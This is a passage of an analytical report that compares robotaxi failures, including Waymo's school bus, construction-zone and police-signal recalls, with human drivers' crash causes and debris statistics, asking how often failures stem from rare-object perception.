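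In March 2023, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape into a street where a storm had brought down overhead wires. This is a good candidate for a rare-object perception failure, because tape and hanging wires are thin, like the chains that robotaxis have hit at parking-lot entrances, and the cars may not have detected them in time. By contrast, a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine and stays there has probably detected the engine, which is large and covered in lights, but can't find an acceptable way out.

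The log has limited value for judging today's robotaxis. Cruise no longer runs a robotaxi service, and Waymo has replaced its software many times since. Firefighters recorded what they could see from outside, which seldom shows what the software had detected. They also had no reason to record the times a robotaxi pulled over correctly.

California's 2026 rules make it less necessary for the software to understand an emergency scene. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic request that directs a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, so a car that receives it can stay away without recognizing caution tape. Companies must also report immobilized vehicles to the DMV. These reports should eventually provide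 a better count of stalls than a fire department's log.

### The December 2025 power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left about 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at intersections, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers must, but that its cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. However, the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

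A queue like this can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. In an invented example, ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after 20 minutes a car that asks for help has 200 requests ahead of it and waits 10 minutes. Cars waiting this long can block the street even if their software works exactly as designed at every intersection.

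The cars had evidently detected that the signals were dark, and their software had a rule for this situation. The failure came from the confirmation step, which Waymo had added as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. The company said it would adapt these checks to its current scale and give its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is useful because companies rarely publish how often their cars handle an unusual situation successfully. But Waymo didn't give a matching number of failures. The failure rate would have been about 1 percent if cars had stalled at another 70 signals, or about 9 percent if they had stalled at another 700.

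### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street toward the right side of a bus that was letting students off. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo said at the time that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the angle at which the car approached.

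A blocked view would make this a perception problem, but hardly one about a rare object. When Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, it gave NHTSA a different explanation for a series of similar events. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that used a new method to predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

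In these cases, the system had detected the bus and started to yield to it. The failure came from a wrong prediction about the other vehicle, combined with a rule that gave too much weight to clearing its path. It could also be described as a misinterpretation of the scene, since a bus with its stop arm out is not usually trying to leave. Waymo's fix is consistent with the explanation about priorities, because the changed software puts staying put for a stopped school bus ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way.

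Waymo's software recall to fix illegal school bus passing covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behavior, all between September 25 and November 14, 2025, and no collisions. It finished updating the cars on November 17. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

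The violations continued. By December, the Austin school district had counted 19, including five after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that Waymo hadn't updated yet, because the update took until November 17. But the incidents of January 12 and 14, 2026, which NTSB investigators are examining, happened after the update was complete. By late January, Austin's count had reached 23 (Education Week, 2026). Schools in Atlanta reported six violations, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

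In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified occurred after Waymo finished the software update. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the public filing hides the total.

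This shows that the update didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA had many more months after the fix in which to find incidents, so most could have come later even if the update had halved the rate. St-Pierre reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. If the later incidents had a different cause, such as a failure to detect a stop arm from the side, the explanation in the recall wouldn't apply to them. NHTSA intends to determine their causes as part of the query.

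### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's 2026 recall over construction zones covers two groups of events. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction on May 18 by driving between the cones that marked the closure.

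In the Phoenix case, "did not recognize" could mean that the software missed the signs altogether, or that it detected them but did not interpret them as an instruction to stay off the ramp. Both are recognition failures, but the object was a road sign, which a highway agency puts up for drivers to notice.

Waymo attributed the seven Bay Area cars' entries to wrong priorities "and/or" failed recognition, and left the form's field for the cause blank. All seven cars may have recognized the closure and entered it to avoid something else, all seven may have failed to recognize it, or the cause may have differed from car to car. Recognition therefore failed in at least 6 of the 13 entries (46 percent) and possibly in all of them.

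News coverage sometimes omitted this uncertainty. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* says the software repeatedly failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones. That matches Waymo's account of what happened in Phoenix, but it is only one of the explanations Waymo left open for the Bay Area.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" near where several lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). His account doesn't establish the cause either. The planner could have been weighing the closure against nearby traffic, or the software could equally have had trouble locating the lanes.

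Waymo's remedy addressed both explanations. The company improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. It presumably thought both problems were real, though it may have fixed one only as a precaution. Waymo also took steps to identify planned construction zones in advance, so that a car can avoid a closure without having to detect the cones.

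The same layout of cones may have misled several of the seven cars. Counted by date, the 13 entries come down to three episodes.

Waymo stopped freeway driving after the May events and began resuming it on June 25. The company stresses in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that it restricted its freeway service voluntarily and told state and federal regulators about the problem.

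### California's freeway order

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The California DMV responded by barring Waymo from driving or testing its driverless cars on any freeway in the state, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

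The order took effect on November 11. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* pointed out that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. It will lift the restriction once Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

Waymo replied that the construction-zone events on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV was concerned about what could happen if the incursions continued. A car that enters a work zone ten times without hitting anyone may just have had no workers in its path. Waymo also halted its freeway rides outside California. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that safety problems had now led the company to stop freeway rides in California twice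 in 2026.

The patrol vehicles on Highway 280 were conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that someone can remove debris or clear a crash ahead. Hogan found the first one confusing but slowed down and stayed behind the police. According to Rivers, the Waymo tried to overtake the police and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

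The car had very probably detected the patrol vehicles, since it tried to go around them, and a patrol car with its lights on is a familiar object. Most likely, the software treated a slow, weaving vehicle as something to pass and did not infer that the police were closing the whole road. Without the logs, it remains possible that the software set the wrong priority, for example by recognizing the police activity but giving more weight to getting clear of a vehicle moving unpredictably.

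A traffic break is an unusual situation that may also involve an unusual object. If officers slow traffic because a ladder is lying in the road, a robotaxi that gets past them may reach the ladder at speed.

### Closed lanes and police hand signals

Waymo filed its two fleet-wide recalls on November 19, 2026. According to Rivers, the recall for closed freeway lanes followed eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The first eight presumably include those involving the three cars near Burlingame.

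Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, in what Waymo calls "unusual circumstances," its cars may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo's description leaves unclear whether the software missed the closure, misread it or gave it too little weight. Waymo hasn't finished a software fix and is keeping its cars off freeways until it does. It reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

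The June remedy was supposed to address both recognition and priorities. The new incidents are some evidence that it was incomplete, but they don't show which part fell short. Construction crews arrange closures in many ways, so software that handles a tapering row of cones may still fail when a closure begins just after a ramp.

The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating its software on November 6, before filing the recall.

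The system had detected the officer in this case and understood the signal well enough to obey it. It then lost sight of the officer, a limit of perception that human drivers share whenever a truck blocks their view. A person would normally assume that an instruction to stop still applies, but the software apparently didn't carry it forward. The failure is therefore best described as a misunderstanding of the situation, triggered by a gap in perception. Cruise's 2023 collision with an articulated bus also involved a blocked view of something its software had already detected.

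Of the four recalls on school buses, construction zones, closed lanes and hand signals, this is the only one that Waymo linked to a collision.

### How many times it went right

None of these records shows how often robotaxis handle the same situations correctly. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, NHTSA could calculate what fraction of encounters ended in a violation. It also asked what part remote workers play in deciding whether a car may pass a bus, which matters because a person might have made the error in a given case.

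Mileage is only a rough substitute for the number of stopped school buses Waymo's cars met, because most of the miles involved no school bus. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fall within seven weeks, or about 14 million miles, which is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Twelve violations would be 0.1 percent of encounters if the cars met 12,000 stopped buses in that time, and 1 percent if they met 1,200.

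The 12 citations are probably also an undercount. Cameras mounted on Austin's buses recorded the violations there, according to Education Week. In a district without such cameras, a bus driver or bystander would have to notice and report a passing robotaxi, so the number of known violations depends partly on how many buses have cameras. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which could reflect either fewer violations or less enforcement.

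Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company didn't include the figures in its filing. A fair comparison would need the rate of violations per encounter for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Even if Waymo's rate were lower, that wouldn't fully address NHTSA's concern, because a defect in shared software can make thousands of cars repeat the same violation until the company changes the software.

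Calculating a failure rate for freeway closures would require the total number of closures that Waymo's cars encountered, including those they passed or avoided correctly. Eleven incidents in about six weeks could come from a few hundred encounters or many thousands. Waymo could probably calculate that total from its logs and public closure schedules.

### Unusual situations or unusual objects

Hogan argues that robotaxis drive well in normal conditions but struggle in unexpected situations. The events here support part of that argument. The next table lists the apparent source of each failure.

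| Events | What the car had to respond to | Where the failure seems to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Power outage, December 2025 | Dark traffic signals | Delayed answers from remote workers |
| School buses before the update | A stopped school bus | Wrong prediction and wrong priority |
| School buses after the update | A stopped school bus | Unknown |
| Phoenix ramps, six entries | Closure signs | Signs missed or misunderstood |
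| Bay Area freeway, seven entries | Cones | Wrong priority, failed recognition or both |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Police vehicles | Probably the meaning of the scene |
| Closed lanes, 11 incidents | Closed freeway lanes | Not stated |
| Hand signals, one collision | A police officer | The signal's meaning, after a blocked view |

Every object in the table is ordinary. School buses are yellow and traffic cones are orange so that drivers will notice them, and a developer can easily collect thousands of pictures of each. If detecting unfamiliar objects were the main obstacle for robotaxis, at least some of these recalls would probably involve one.

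Adding these four recalls to the ten for collisions and road hazards lowers the share of recalls that involved a rare-object perception failure from 20–30 percent to 14–21 percent. The share therefore depends on whether the count includes failures that usually end without a crash.

Some of these events aren't unusual. School buses stop every school day, and freeway construction is routine enough for agencies to publish schedules. In each event, something has temporarily changed the normal rules of the road. A stop arm, a row of cones, an officer's raised hand and a dark signal all require a driver to depart from what the lane markings and the map suggest. A system can detect all of these and still drive as it normally would.

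These sources probably also overrepresent unusual situations relative to unrecognized objects. Police officers, firefighters and school districts complain when a robotaxi ignores them, and they have the standing to get a regulator's attention. If a robotaxi fails to detect an object on an empty street and does no damage, nobody files a complaint, so such events could outnumber all the incidents in the table without leaving a public record.

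The count of rare-object failures could also change if unusual arrangements of common objects were classified as rare objects. A construction zone is a collection of cones, signs, barriers and trucks, and software may have to recognize the whole arrangement much as it recognizes a single object. Treating an unusual arrangement of cones as a rare object could add up to 13 failures from the Phoenix and Bay Area events. That would stretch the definition, since each cone and sign is common, but as with rare objects, a developer may have few recorded examples of any particular layout.

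The evidence shows that robotaxis repeatedly fail around objects that they have detected or should easily detect, because they misread the scene or rank their options badly. We can't conclude that these failures are more common than failures to detect rare objects, because we don't know how many closures, stopped buses, ladders and loose cables the cars encountered, or how many of each they handled correctly.

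## What causes human drivers' crashes

People also drive into ladders, mattresses and deer, so the share of robotaxi failures that involve unusual objects should be compared with the share for human drivers. A robotaxi share of 3 percent would look high if debris played a part in 1 percent of human drivers' crashes, but low if it played a part in 10 percent.

For half a century, researchers have studied why human drivers crash. Most of their categories describe the driver's error, and few record what was in the road. The best figures on debris come from separate studies of police reports.

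### How researchers assigned causes

*Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979) describes how a team at Indiana University investigated crashes in the 1970s. The researchers collected police reports, sent technicians to the scenes of 2,258 crashes, and had specialists examine 420 crashes in depth. They counted a factor as a cause if the crash would not have happened without it. The specialists found that human factors were at least a probable cause in 93 percent of the crashes they examined, the road environment in 34 percent and the vehicle in 13 percent, with some crashes counted in more than one category. The leading human causes were improper lookout, excessive speed and inattention.

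A later federal review instead assigned each crash one primary cause. Analysts read 1,183 crash reports from 1991 to 1993, then weighted the results by severity to bring them closer to the national mix of crashes. Khan and colleagues summarize the review as background to their work on disengagements.

| Primary cause | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Recognition error | 44% |
| Decision error, such as tailgating or misjudging a gap | 23% |
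| Alcohol, drowsiness or illness | 14% |
| Erratic action, such as losing control or running a light | 8% |
| Slippery road | 8% |
| Vehicle defect | 3% |

The review covered nine kinds of crash, including rear-end crashes, lane changes, left turns and cars leaving the road. None of the nine is a collision with an object or animal in the lane. If a driver swerved around a ladder and went off the road, the analysts could have recorded an "evasive maneuver", a kind of erratic action. The 44 percent therefore comes from a set of crashes that mostly excluded unusual objects.

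The largest study of this type is the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) describes a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007, for which investigators gathered information at the scene. For each crash they named a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, and to the vehicle and the environment in about 2 percent each. Recognition errors accounted for 41 percent of the crashes assigned to drivers, decision errors for 33 percent, and performance errors, such as overcorrecting, for 11 percent.

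NHTSA cautions that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault, although people often quote the 94 percent as the share of crashes that human error causes. Because the critical reason is the last failure before the crash, it can also leave out an unusual object. If a driver looks down at a phone and hits a mattress on the freeway, the last failure is the driver's distraction. The mattress was just as necessary to the crash, but the crash is counted in the 41 percent only as a recognition error.

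These studies all reconstruct the driver's behavior after the event, partly from what drivers say. Naturalistic studies instead record volunteers' ordinary driving with cameras in their cars. In the best-known one, researchers at Virginia Tech equipped 100 cars in the early 2000s and recorded about two million miles of driving. Drivers had been inattentive just before nearly 80 percent of the crashes and 65 percent of the near-crashes. But "inattention" included drowsiness and some glances at mirrors, and the study captured fewer than 100 crashes, many of them minor. Inattention before a crash also didn't necessarily cause it, since people often look away from the road without hitting anything.

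In-car video could show how people respond to debris, but researchers have rarely used it this way. *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) cites one analysis of SHRP 2, a large naturalistic driving study, but that analysis covers objects on and beside the road in general.

### What "recognition error" means for people

Crash researchers use "recognition error" to mean that a driver failed to notice something, not that the driver saw it and didn't know what it was. In the 1,183-case review, these errors consist of inattention, looking without seeing, and an obstructed view. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) gives a finer breakdown. The largest group, at about 20 percent of the crashes assigned to drivers, is "inadequate surveillance", which covers drivers who failed to look or who looked and missed what was there. Distraction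 inside the car accounts for about 11 percent, distraction outside it for 4 percent, and daydreaming and similar lapses for 3 percent.

In nearly all of these cases, the driver would have easily recognized the object if they had been paying attention, as when someone reading a message runs into a stopped bus.

An automated system doesn't get distracted, and its sensors cover the whole scene many times a second. When it misjudges an unfamiliar object, its sensors have often recorded the object, but its software misinterprets the data. Another car with the same software may then repeat the error, as happened with the towed pickup. When a human driver misses something while looking at a phone, a second driver would probably notice it.

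People are also good at handling objects they have never seen on a road. A driver who comes across a chicken coop on the freeway may be surprised, but will immediately recognize that it is solid and should be avoided.

Some human recognition errors also occur in automated vehicles, such as those caused by a blocked view. Looking without seeing partly resembles an automated vehicle's failure to recognize a rare object, because people tend to miss what they don't expect, such as a motorcycle when they are checking for cars. But the motorcycle's rarity affects where drivers direct their attention, not whether they can identify it.

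Khan and colleagues expect automated systems to share recognition, decision and control errors with human drivers. These categories are useful for sorting errors broadly, but the percentages for humans and automated systems aren't comparable. Testing companies attributed 17 percent of California disengagements to perception, while the human figure for recognition errors is 44 percent. This doesn't mean automated systems have less than half as much trouble recognizing things. Most of the human figure comes from people who weren't looking or had their view blocked, so it provides very little evidence of how often drivers fail to recognize an unfamiliar object they can see.

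### How many crashes better sensing would prevent

IIHS researchers used the national survey's case files to estimate how many crashes automated vehicles would avoid if they perceived hazards better than people but took the same risks. They sorted drivers' errors into sensing, predicting, planning, execution and incapacitation, categories that resemble the stages of an automated driving system. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020) reports that sensing errors alone accounted for 23 percent of crashes and incapacitation, for example by alcohol or sleep, for 10 percent, so such vehicles might prevent only about a third of crashes.

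IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) sorts the remaining crashes into three groups: those that involved poor driving decisions, such as speeding or misjudging what others would do (61 percent of all crashes), those caused by vehicle failures (2 percent) and those with unknown causes (4 percent). The first group includes errors that an engineer would call prediction errors.

The 23 percent is lower than the survey's 41 percent for recognition errors mainly because the two figures, which come from largely the same crashes, were counted differently. NHTSA's investigators recorded the last failure, while IIHS counted a crash only if sensing errors were the sole kind of driver error in it. A crash in which a driver was speeding and also failed to notice a stopped car could be in NHTSA's 41 percent but not in IIHS's 23. Because the categories don't match exactly, the 18-point difference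 is only a rough guide to how many crashes combined a recognition error with another kind.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), which Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* describes as a coalition of automated-vehicle companies and advocacy groups, objected the same day. PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) argues that companies can program their cars never to speed or break traffic laws, and that the study blames such behavior for 38 percent of crashes. Adding this to the 34 percent reported in the news (IIHS's rounded figures add up to 33) gives 72 percent. PAVE also describes the estimate as a share of road deaths, but IIHS counted crashes, most of which kill nobody.

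IIHS and PAVE disagree less than it seems from the numbers. IIHS's estimate applied only if automated cars drove too much like people, and IIHS concluded that designers must put safety ahead of riders' wish for speed. PAVE replied that designers already intended to. They mainly disagree about whether companies would let passengers choose faster or more aggressive driving, which IIHS thought possible and PAVE thought unlikely.

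Later evidence supports PAVE on this point, at least for one company. Teoh and colleagues found a 68 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes for driverless Waymos, about twice what the 2020 estimate expected from better sensing and sobriety alone. The comparison is indirect because the estimate assumed that every vehicle would drive itself, while Waymos share the road with human drivers who still run into them.

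Neither figure helps much in estimating how often rare objects cause automated driving failures. IIHS assumed sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction, so its estimate contains no crashes in which an automated car misses a chain or misjudges a towed pickup. PAVE's 72 percent rests on the same assumption, so both figures cover the human errors that automation would eliminate but leave out any new errors it would introduce.

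### Debris and animals

National crash databases don't record whether debris contributed to a crash, so researchers at the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety combined them with police reports from Michigan, apparently the only state that publishes its full reports. They searched for codes that suggested debris, such as a collision with a loose object, and found 24,375 possible cases from 2018 to 2023. They then read 901 of these reports, including nearly all the fatal and serious-injury crashes and about 1 percent of those without injuries.

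From the narratives, the researchers confirmed debris in 74 percent of the crashes without injuries but in only 29 percent of the fatal ones. Many of the unconfirmed cases involved wreckage from a crash moments earlier, which they didn't count as debris. They applied the confirmation rates for each type and severity of crash to the national totals.

Counting by the codes alone gives 1,539 deaths from debris nationally over the six years, more than three times the adjusted estimate of 433.

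The final estimate is that debris contributes to 53,287 crashes, 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* gives 6,138,359 police-reported crashes for 2023, so debris contributes to about 0.9 percent of crashes. Its share of deaths is smaller, at 0.18 percent, or 433 of the 239,173 deaths on US roads from 2018 through 2023. The 239,173 total comes from annual figures in IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Collisions with fixed objects and animals* (2026).

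An earlier estimate gives a similar number of crashes but more deaths. *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (Tefft, 2016) put the annual figures at 50,658 crashes and 125 deaths, or about 0.4 percent of all road deaths in those years. That study had only 132 detailed reports to check, too few to calculate separate confirmation rates for severe crashes, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't show that debris has become less deadly.

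Even within the 0.9 percent, many drivers did not fail to notice anything. The newer study separates three ways in which debris leads to a crash:

| What happened, 2018–2023 | Crashes | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object falling from or thrown up by another vehicle hit a car, or a car hit it | 139,701 | 101 | 0.7 |
| A vehicle hit an object lying in the road | 145,436 | 122 | 0.8 |
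| A driver avoided an object and then crashed | 34,586 | 210 | 6.1 |

Nearly half the deaths happened after a driver tried to avoid the object, usually by swerving. These drivers had evidently seen it, so in the terms used for automated systems, perception worked but the choice or execution of the maneuver failed. When an object falls from the truck ahead, a driver may see it but have no time to react. Only the table's middle row is likely to include many drivers who didn't notice the object, and it accounts for 0.4 percent of all police-reported crashes and 0.05 percent of deaths. Even in that row, some drivers must have seen the object but been unable to stop, or decided that hitting it was safer.

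The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety notes that striking debris is sometimes less dangerous than a sudden evasive maneuver. A robotaxi may drive over a small object for the same reason.

Much of the debris is also fairly ordinary. Of the 426 Michigan crashes in which the researchers confirmed debris, 68 involved tires, the most common object by far. Vehicle parts of all kinds accounted for 29 percent of debris crashes after weighting, and fallen cargo for 19 percent. The cargo included seven mattresses or box springs, six sofas and five kayaks. The researchers also list other objects without a count, including a chicken coop, a cattle trough and a child's playhouse. A developer could collect many pictures of tires on roads, but would have trouble preparing for each of these other objects individually.

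Animals are involved in many more crashes than debris. NHTSA sorts crashes by their first harmful event, the first impact or other event that causes damage or injury. In 2023, that event was a collision with a live animal in 337,647 crashes (5.5 percent). In another 89,400 crashes (1.5 percent), it was a collision with some other or unknown object that wasn't fixed in place. This last group may also include people on skateboards or scooters, who have no row of their own in the table, so it isn't a reliable count of crashes with strange objects.

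| What the crash involved | Share of police-reported crashes | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Road debris, 2018–2023 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Live animals, 2023 | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Fixed objects, 2023 | 14.2% | 20% |

The death figures for animals and fixed objects come from IIHS. In 2024, 210 people died in crashes that began with an animal, or 0.5 percent of the 39,254 road deaths that year. Most of these crashes probably didn't involve rare objects, since 77 percent of the animals in a review of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2002 were deer, which are common beside rural roads. Even if every animal and all debris counted as unusual, they would account for about 6 percent of human drivers' crashes and less than 1 percent of deaths.

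The fixed objects are mostly trees, utility poles and traffic barriers. They are involved in more than a hundred times as many deaths as debris is, and few drivers hit them because they don't recognize them. In 2024, 42 percent of drivers killed in fixed-object crashes were over the usual legal alcohol limit. IIHS also lists speed, falling asleep, inattention and poor visibility among the reasons people leave the road.

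### Comparing people with robotaxis

For comparison with human drivers, 18 of the 1,033 driverless-car crashes in federal reports through June 2025 were collisions with debris and 10 were with animals.

| | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Live animals | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Both | 6.4% | 2.7% |

Debris accounts for about twice the share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but debris and animals together account for less than half the share. Adding the 13 collisions with chains, cables and ropes raises the driverless total to only 4 percent. The human data have no separate figure for these collisions, because police seldom record a car touching a chain at a parking-lot entrance. None of these differences is good evidence of how well either kind of driver recognizes objects, because the two columns cover different roads and reporting rules.

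Tefft found that 33 percent of debris crashes happened on Interstate highways, compared with 8 percent of other crashes. Cargo and tires are more likely to come off at high speed, and drivers have less time to react. Combining this split with the newer total suggests that debris plays a part in roughly 3.5 percent of crashes on Interstates and 0.6 percent elsewhere. The lower figure is the better benchmark for the federal data, which cover a period when robotaxis drove few freeway miles, and the driverless share of 1.7 percent looks worse against it. Debris should also become a larger share of robotaxi crashes as companies expand onto freeways, even if their software doesn't change. For animals, the bias is in the opposite direction, since a robotaxi in San Francisco meets very few deer.

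The reporting threshold probably matters even more. A person who runs over a piece of cardboard and scratches a bumper normally doesn't report it, but a robotaxi company had to. If 22 percent of the 1,033 driverless crashes were police-reportable, as in Teoh and colleagues' sample, that would leave about 227. If two of the 18 debris collisions were among them, the debris share would match the human 0.9 percent. The actual number of police-reportable debris collisions could well be lower or higher.

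Differences in speed distort comparisons of harm between human drivers and robotaxis. With equal braking, a car needs almost seven times the distance to stop from 65 mph as from 25 mph, and a swerve at 65 mph is far more likely to end in a rollover. The human death figures include many high-speed crashes, while most robotaxi contacts with objects happen on slower streets. City robotaxis would therefore probably have a low rate of injury from debris even if they noticed it no better than people do.

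Shares can also mislead when one group crashes less overall. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes, 9 of them involving debris. A fleet that drives the same distance, hits debris just as often and avoids two-thirds of all other crashes would have about 339 crashes, 2.7 percent of them involving debris. Debris's share triples even though the fleet hits debris no more often. Since Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do, this effect could explain some of the apparent excess in the driverless column.

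Comparing collisions per mile would avoid that problem. NHTSA estimates that people drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023, so they have roughly one police-reported debris crash per 61 million miles on all roads. The IIHS comparison covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Average drivers would have had fewer than one such crash over that distance, and fewer still on city streets. Over Waymo's 271 million miles through June 2026, they would have had four or five, without adjusting for the small number of freeway miles. Several years of driverless service are therefore too little to establish whether robotaxis have more or fewer serious debris crashes than people, unless the difference is very large.
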